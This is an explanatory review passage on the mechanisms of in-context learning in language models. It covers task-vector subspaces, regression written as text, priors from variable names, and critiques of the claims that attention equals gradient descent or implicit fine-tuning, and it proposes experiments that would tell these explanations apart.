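A task vector of 4,096 numbers is compact only in comparison with the whole prompt. Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, argue that far fewer of its dimensions matter. They start from regression tasks whose weight vectors all lie in an r-dimensional subspace:

w = Uβ

where the columns of U span the subspace and β holds r coordinates. Ridge regression then splits exactly into a regression on those r coordinates and a leakage term from the other directions. By analogy, they expect a language model's information about related tasks to occupy a small subspace of its activations.

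One experiment tested Llama 3 8B on 34 factual relations, such as country and capital, with 12 examples per prompt. Disrupting the examples, for instance by shuffling the answers, reduced accuracy from 66% to 40%. The experiment then copied part of the final token's activation at layer 30 from the run with intact examples into the disrupted run. Copying a 73-dimensional subspace raised accuracy to 60.5%, recovering 78.8% of the loss, while copying the other 4,023 dimensions recovered none of it. When the subspace came from a prompt for a different relation, the model answered according to that relation 58.8% of the time, compared with about 3% for other subspaces of the same size.

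These results show that a few dimensions control the answer, but they are poor evidence that the dimensions encode a rule. The intact run contained the same query, and layer 30 is near the end of a 32-layer network, so the copied activation may already have held the answer "Paris". This is more likely because Tang and colleagues built the subspace from the directions that varied most closely with the output vectors of the correct answers. Swapping relations has the same weakness, because the inserted activation came from a run on the same subject. Hendel and colleagues used a dummy query to exclude this possibility.

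The subspace also mattered less in other tests. When the task was to infer from the examples whether to translate into French or Spanish, it restored only 40.5% of the lost accuracy. Tang and colleagues also inserted activation changes into prompts without examples. With only the dimensions outside the subspace, accuracy rose from 39% when the changes came from one example to 58% when they came from twelve.

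### Learning a rule or naming one

The insertion experiments show that, for many simple tasks, a language model condenses its examples into an activation vector that it can reuse for other queries. They locate the boundary between learning (A) and rule application (f), but they don't show how A computes the vector. A could produce a vector that improves with more examples by averaging, Bayesian updating or gradient descent, and f would apply it the same way in each case.

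The vector may also just identify a task that the model already knows, which is the kind of lookup that Wies and colleagues analyse. For factual tasks this is almost certainly the case, because the capital of Peru cannot be worked out from examples of other countries' capitals. The letter tasks also suggest lookup. "Next letter" and "previous letter" are equally simple rules, but with examples in the prompt LLaMA 13B reached 0.94 on the first and 0.50 on the second, presumably because the alphabet appears in forward order far more often in text.

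In the small regression models of Yang, Lin and colleagues, each prompt had a newly drawn weight vector, so a vector extracted from the model must contain values inferred from the examples if it works. The corresponding test for a language model needs rules with a parameter value that pretraining is unlikely to have covered, such as moving every letter seven places along the alphabet. If a vector extracted from a few such examples also worked on letters absent from them, it would have to contain more than a label for a task learned in pretraining.

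## Testing language models on regression and against gradient descent

Researchers can write a regression problem as text and give it to an ordinary language model to see whether it behaves like the small transformers trained on regression. This comparison is less exact than the earlier ones because a language model receives numbers as text tokens. *Quantifying the added value of human forecaster discussions* (2026) notes that neither these tokens nor the usual training loss directly encodes numerical distance. If the right answer is 10.00, squared error treats 9.99 as almost perfect and 3.52 as far off, but a loss on tokens counts both as wrong from the first digit. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026), all the models struggled to compare two numbers in different notations when the numbers differed by less than about 7%, even after several examples.

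Pretraining on text doesn't directly reward regression, and nobody knows what prior over functions it gives a model. Garg and colleagues chose the distribution of their weight vectors, so they could calculate the lowest possible error. When a language model makes a large error, it may be using a poor method, or a good method with a prior that doesn't suit the problem.

### Regression problems written as text

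Vacareanu, Negru and colleagues (2024), in *From Words to Numbers*, tested 12 language models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B. Each prompt contained 50 examples, written as lines of named features and outputs, then a 51st input and an instruction to answer with only a number. For linear problems, they drew the inputs from a standard Gaussian and the nonzero weights uniformly between 0 and 100. They gave the same examples to standard regression methods with default settings and to simple rules, such as predicting the average output. Each experiment used 100 random datasets.

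These are some of the mean absolute errors when only one of three inputs affected the output:

| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.12 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.14 |
| GPT-4 | 2.26 |
| Gradient boosting | 2.58 |
| Random forest | 5.32 |

A typical output is about 40 in size, so GPT-4 was off by roughly 6% and Claude 3 Opus by 0.4%. Claude 3 Opus could hardly have done better, because Vacareanu and colleagues rounded the inputs to two decimal places. Rounding shifts an input by 0.0025 on average, which causes an error of about 0.125 when the average weight is 50. This probably explains nearly all of linear regression's error.

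Random forests and gradient boosting usually predict with step functions, which fit a straight line poorly, so doing better than a random forest is less impressive than it sounds. The problem was also easy because it had no noise and only one relevant input. A model could find the right column and draw a line through two of the examples. Vacareanu and colleagues compare errors and not individual predictions, so their results don't show whether Claude 3 Opus was doing that or something closer to least squares. The models' own explanations don't settle this either, because they were sometimes inconsistent with the numbers the models predicted.

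The language models also did well on several nonlinear functions. Vacareanu and colleagues made up one function, a rising line with oscillations, to avoid functions that might have appeared in the pretraining data. Eight of the ten best methods on it were language models. But the language models did poorly when randomly initialised neural networks generated the outputs. Garg and colleagues' transformer predicted the outputs of two-layer networks well after training on such networks, so the poor results may come from biases that models acquire during pretraining on text.

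To see how fast the models learned, Vacareanu and colleagues added up each model's losses as the number of examples, n, grew and checked whether a straight line, a square root or a logarithm fitted the total best. Logarithmic growth means the error shrinks roughly as 1/n, and a straight line means it doesn't shrink. For Claude 3 Opus, the logarithm fitted best on both linear problems in this test. On one standard nonlinear benchmark, the straight line fitted best for every language model, as it did for most of the conventional methods.

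### Rough and smooth functions

*In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (Akata, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) uses functions drawn from Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over functions. A formula called the kernel sets how strongly the outputs at two inputs are correlated, based on the distance between the inputs, and so determines how smooth the functions are. If the kernel is known, Gaussian process regression gives the best possible prediction. Akata and colleagues used one kernel that produces jagged functions and one that produces very smooth ones, each with a short and a long length scale, in one to four input dimensions. The prompts contained up to 49 noisy examples.

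The main models were Qwen-3 with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Their errors generally approached those of Gaussian process regression as the number of examples grew, and stayed well below the expected error of copying the nearest example's output. The 14-billion model did better than the 8-billion one, but the 32-billion model brought no significant further gain. Among the other families, the Gemma 3 models did fairly well and the Mistral models did very poorly. The only Llama model that did better than copying was the one with 70 billion parameters, and it did so only occasionally.

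Copying is a weak standard here, because a model that ignored its examples and always predicted zero would do at least as well. The paper gives a variance of 0.001 for both the functions and the noise. With these values, perfect knowledge of the function would leave an expected absolute error of 0.025, and always predicting zero would give 0.036. Copying can't get below 0.036 even when the neighbour is arbitrarily close, because the copied output has its own noise.

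A low error in four dimensions is little evidence of learning a function, although Akata and colleagues are also impressed that the errors there were no higher than in one dimension. The nearest of the 49 examples is typically about seven units away, and at that distance even the smoothest kernel in the study, as the paper writes it, gives a correlation between outputs of only about 0.05. The best possible prediction is therefore close to zero on most prompts.

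Akata and colleagues calculated how probable each prediction would be under Gaussian processes with different kernels, to find out which functions the language models favour. The predictions were most probable under the roughest kernel in one dimension, and under the smoothest in three and four dimensions. The one-dimensional result is doubtful, because rough kernels allow a wide range of outputs and so make almost any prediction look plausible. When Akata and colleagues analysed predictions from a smooth Gaussian process in the same way, they found that these too were most probable under the rough kernel. After they corrected for this, the models' predictions were in some cases more probable under smoother kernels, although a preference for short length scales remained. Further training on smooth functions reduced the errors and made the predictions fit smooth kernels better, so the architecture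 does not fix these preferences.

### Expectations that come from words

A language model's prior can also depend on the wording of the prompt. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Variable names provide priors*, gave 20 scientific datasets to five language models: GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3.5-397B. Six of the datasets came out after the training cutoffs of all five models. The researchers measured R², the share of the variation in the outputs that the predictions explain. Always predicting the mean gives an R² of 0.

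With five examples, the language models had a median R² of 0.35, compared with −0.08 for the three best conventional methods. With 100 examples, the two groups were nearly equal, at 0.87 and 0.85. Most of the language models' advantage with five examples came from the variable names. Without the names, their R² fell to about zero with five examples but dropped by only 0.04 with 100. Attaching the names to the wrong columns removed almost all of their benefit.

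Without names, the language models did worse with 25 or more examples than TabPFN, a network pretrained on synthetic tables, much as Garg and colleagues pretrained theirs on synthetic functions. So on purely numerical data, training specifically for the task still gave better results than general pretraining on text.

Ma and colleagues also measured how much the models rely on the inputs' names compared with the examples. One task was to predict how far a beam bends, which depends much more on its depth than on its width. Every example had equal depth and width, so the numbers did not distinguish the two inputs. The models' predictions depended more on the input named "depth," and when the researchers swapped the names, the predictions generally reversed. With neutral names, the predictions did not depend more on either input.

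The researchers then replaced some examples with ones that contradicted the names. They scored each model on a scale from +1 (its predictions followed the names) to −1 (its predictions followed the contradicting examples). When all five examples contradicted the names, the median score was −0.24, compared with −0.86 when the inputs had neutral names. In a version with 20 examples, they fitted a Bayesian learner to prompts with up to five contradicting examples. For four of the five models, the fitted learner predicted well how much weight the names would keep with 8 to 20 such examples.

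This is better evidence about the learning rule than a low error, because the fit was tested on results that weren't used to make it. But a model that took gradient steps from a starting point set by the names would also move gradually towards the examples. Ma and colleagues describe their evidence as behavioural and say it doesn't show whether the models perform Bayesian updating internally.

### Rewriting attention as a weight update

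Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, make a bolder claim than the one in *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*, which concerns a small linear model inside the forward pass. They describe in-context learning as implicit fine-tuning of the language model itself. (Fine-tuning is further training that changes a pretrained model's weights.)

Their argument starts from the familiar link between gradient descent and linear attention. Training a linear layer on inputs x_i adds Σ_i e_i x_iᵀ to its weights, where e_i is minus the learning rate times the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output on example i. For a new input x, the output changes by Σ_i e_i (x_i·x), which is linear attention with the error signals e_i as values. Dai and colleagues run this argument backwards. They drop the softmax from a language model's attention and split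 its sum into a part for the query's own text and a part for the prompt examples. With k_i and v_i for the keys and values of the example tokens, and q for the attention query, the output is

(W_zero + Σ_i v_i k_iᵀ) q

where W_zero is what the layer would apply without examples. The examples thus have the same effect as adding Σ_i v_i k_iᵀ to a weight matrix, and Dai and colleagues call the values v_i "meta-gradients".

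However, the algebra holds whatever the values contain. In gradient descent, e_i depends on how wrong the layer's output was. The value matrix in von Oswald and colleagues' construction computes such an error, w·x_i − y_i, but Dai and colleagues don't show that the values in a language model are errors.

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, derive a similar identity that is exact even with softmax. Let a be the attention output for the query without the examples, δ the change that the examples cause, and W the weights of the next layer. Removing the examples and adding

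ΔW = (Wδ)aᵀ/‖a‖²

to the weights leaves the layer's result unchanged. Suppose, for example, that the attention output is a single number that rises from 2 to 3 when the examples are present, and that the next layer multiplies it by 4. The result rises from 8 to 12, and changing the weight from 4 to 6 without the examples also gives 12. For another query, whose attention output rises from 1 to 2, the weight would have to be 8. Ordinary fine-tuning produces one set of weights for all queries, while this update generally differs from query to query.

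The identity holds for any prompt and even for an untrained network with random weights, so it can't be evidence that a model has learned to learn. Nor does it help to express the update as gradient descent. Dherin and colleagues point out that any change G to a weight matrix is a gradient step of size h on the loss

L(W) = −trace(GᵀW)/h

This loss is linear in W, so it has no minimum unless G is zero, and it may have nothing to do with the task. Evidence that the updates help with the task has to come from experiments. In their experiments, the implicit updates and explicit fine-tuning lowered the test error in similar ways and pointed in similar directions, but the models were transformers trained on linear regression, not language models.

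### Comparing prompting with fine-tuning

Dai and colleagues did run experiments on language models, two GPT models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters. On six text classification datasets, they compared the effect of up to 32 examples in the prompt with that of fine-tuning on the same examples. The fine-tuning changed only the key and value matrices and made one pass through the examples in the order of the prompt. The averages for the smaller model were:

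| Measure | Score | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Share of fine-tuning's corrections that prompting also made | 86% | None |
| Cosine similarity of the changes in attention output | 0.19 | 0.00 for random changes |
| Cosine similarity of the attention to the query's text | 0.44 | 0.34 before fine-tuning |
| Rank correlation of the attention to the examples | 0.19 | 0.00 for random attention |

Almost any accurate method would get a high first score. On one dataset of film reviews, prompting answered 93% of queries correctly, so it was bound to get most of fine-tuning's corrections right. Fine-tuning reached only 74%, up from 71% for the original model, so prompting and fine-tuning behaved very differently. A cosine similarity of 0.19 is also low in absolute terms, since it corresponds to an angle of 79 degrees.

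Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, found a flaw in the second measure. Dai and colleagues had scaled every attention output to length one before calculating the changes. This scaling leaves part of the original output in both changes, which makes them look alike. Deutch and colleagues show that two unrelated random changes, each √3 times as long as the original output, have a similarity of 1/4 after scaling. Without the scaling, the average score in their own runs fell from 0.19 to 0.10.

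They also ran the comparison on an untrained network, which can't learn from examples in its prompt. Over five datasets, its similarity score for attention outputs averaged 0.09, the same as the trained model's. For attention to the query's text, a corrected measure that compares changes in attention averaged 0.22 for the trained model and 0.15 for the untrained one, though most of the difference came from two datasets. The architecture alone therefore seems to account for the similarity in attention outputs, but perhaps not for all of the similarity in attention weights.

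Deutch and colleagues see a more basic mismatch in the direction of information flow. In a forward pass, a layer's output can depend only on the layers before it, whereas its gradient in fine-tuning also depends on all the layers after it. They therefore tested an alternative that updates each layer separately, using the loss of a next-token prediction made directly from that layer's output.

This layer-by-layer method raised the average similarity of attention outputs from 0.10 to 0.17 and of changes in attention from 0.27 to 0.34, but these scores are still low. The method also makes larger updates, and Deutch and colleagues could not rule out that this or some other side effect caused the improvement.

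### The order of the examples

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) object in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* that much of the evidence that in-context learning works by gradient descent comes from hand-built weights and models trained on regression. They argue that this evidence doesn't show what a model pretrained on text does.

Shen and colleagues also argue that the constructed weights are very unlike real ones, because at the size of LLaMA 7B more than 99.99% of the entries in the key and query matrices would be zero, far more than in the actual model. This objection is weak, because expressing the same computation in rotated coordinates would fill the matrices with nonzero entries. Their point about the factor 1/n is stronger, since a language model has to handle prompts with any number of examples.

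Shen and colleagues' main argument is that if in-context learning is equivalent to some algorithm, reordering the examples must affect both equally. Language models' predictions depend on the order of the examples, but gradient descent on all the examples at once does not. Deutch and colleagues reply that gradient descent also depends on order if it takes one example at a time, as in Dai and colleagues' fine-tuning. Shen and colleagues had already tested one-at-a-time updates and the Adam optimiser on LLaMA 7B, and found both much less sensitive to order than in-context learning.

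The effect of example order on one-at-a-time gradient descent depends on the step size. Suppose the weights w start at zero and each example changes them by −η(w·x − y)x. For the prompt (1, 0) → 2, (1, 1) → 1 and the query (0, 1), η = 1 gives a prediction of −1 in this order and 1 in the reverse order, while η = 0.1 gives 0.08 and 0.10. The experiment is therefore evidence against gradient descent with the step sizes tested, but not against one-at-a-time updates in general. The language models' dependence on order is equally a problem for the claim that they run exact OLS or ridge regression, since neither method depends on order.

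Shen and colleagues also compared the outputs of prompting and fine-tuning, using one to eight examples from four classification datasets. The ten most probable next tokens overlapped less between prompting and fine-tuning than between two prompts with the same examples in a different order. But two fine-tuned versions of the model, with different learning rates and amounts of training, mostly had little overlap with each other either, so even two runs of gradient descent might show a small overlap.

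Shen and colleagues could not test every part of the network that might contain a small model, and they concede that a universal equivalence may be too strong a hypothesis. Their results are mainly evidence against the claim that prompting does what fine-tuning the language model would do. *Can Gradient Descent Simulate Prompting?* (2025) also treats the two as different, since it aims to make gradient descent behave more like prompting.

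### Tests that would separate the explanations

A better test would use prompts on which gradient descent and competing algorithms give different predictions. For instance, a prompt could include an example whose label matches the model's current prediction. Under squared loss, such an example has zero error, so gradient descent that processes one example at a time makes no update. A Bayesian learner, however, becomes more certain and responds less to later examples.

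If the first example is 1 → 2, one gradient step with η = 0.5 and ridge regression with λ = 1 both predict 1 for the input 1. A second example, 1 → 1, matches this prediction, but a third, 1 → 4, does not.

| Method | Prediction without the confirming example | Prediction with it |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, one example at a time | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Ridge regression | 2 | 1.75 |

For a language model, the tester would use the model's current prediction as the confirming output. The tester could also estimate the step size η from the effect of swapping two examples and check whether the same value predicts the model's answers on other prompts. If every prompt needs a different η, the model isn't running gradient descent with a fixed step size.

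Scrambling the outputs should hardly affect a model that only recognises a familiar task, while gradient descent and ridge regression would both fit the scrambled outputs.

The claim about implicit fine-tuning needs a different test, because fine-tuning on text uses a loss on token probabilities. That loss still has a gradient when the model gives the right answer without being certain, so even an example the model already predicts correctly would have some effect. A tester could compare the internal changes caused by a prompt with those caused by fine-tuning separately on the same examples, on other examples of the same task, and on the same inputs with swapped labels. If prompting works like fine-tuning, its changes should be clearly most similar to those from fine-tuning on the same examples, and this difference should disappear in an untrained network.
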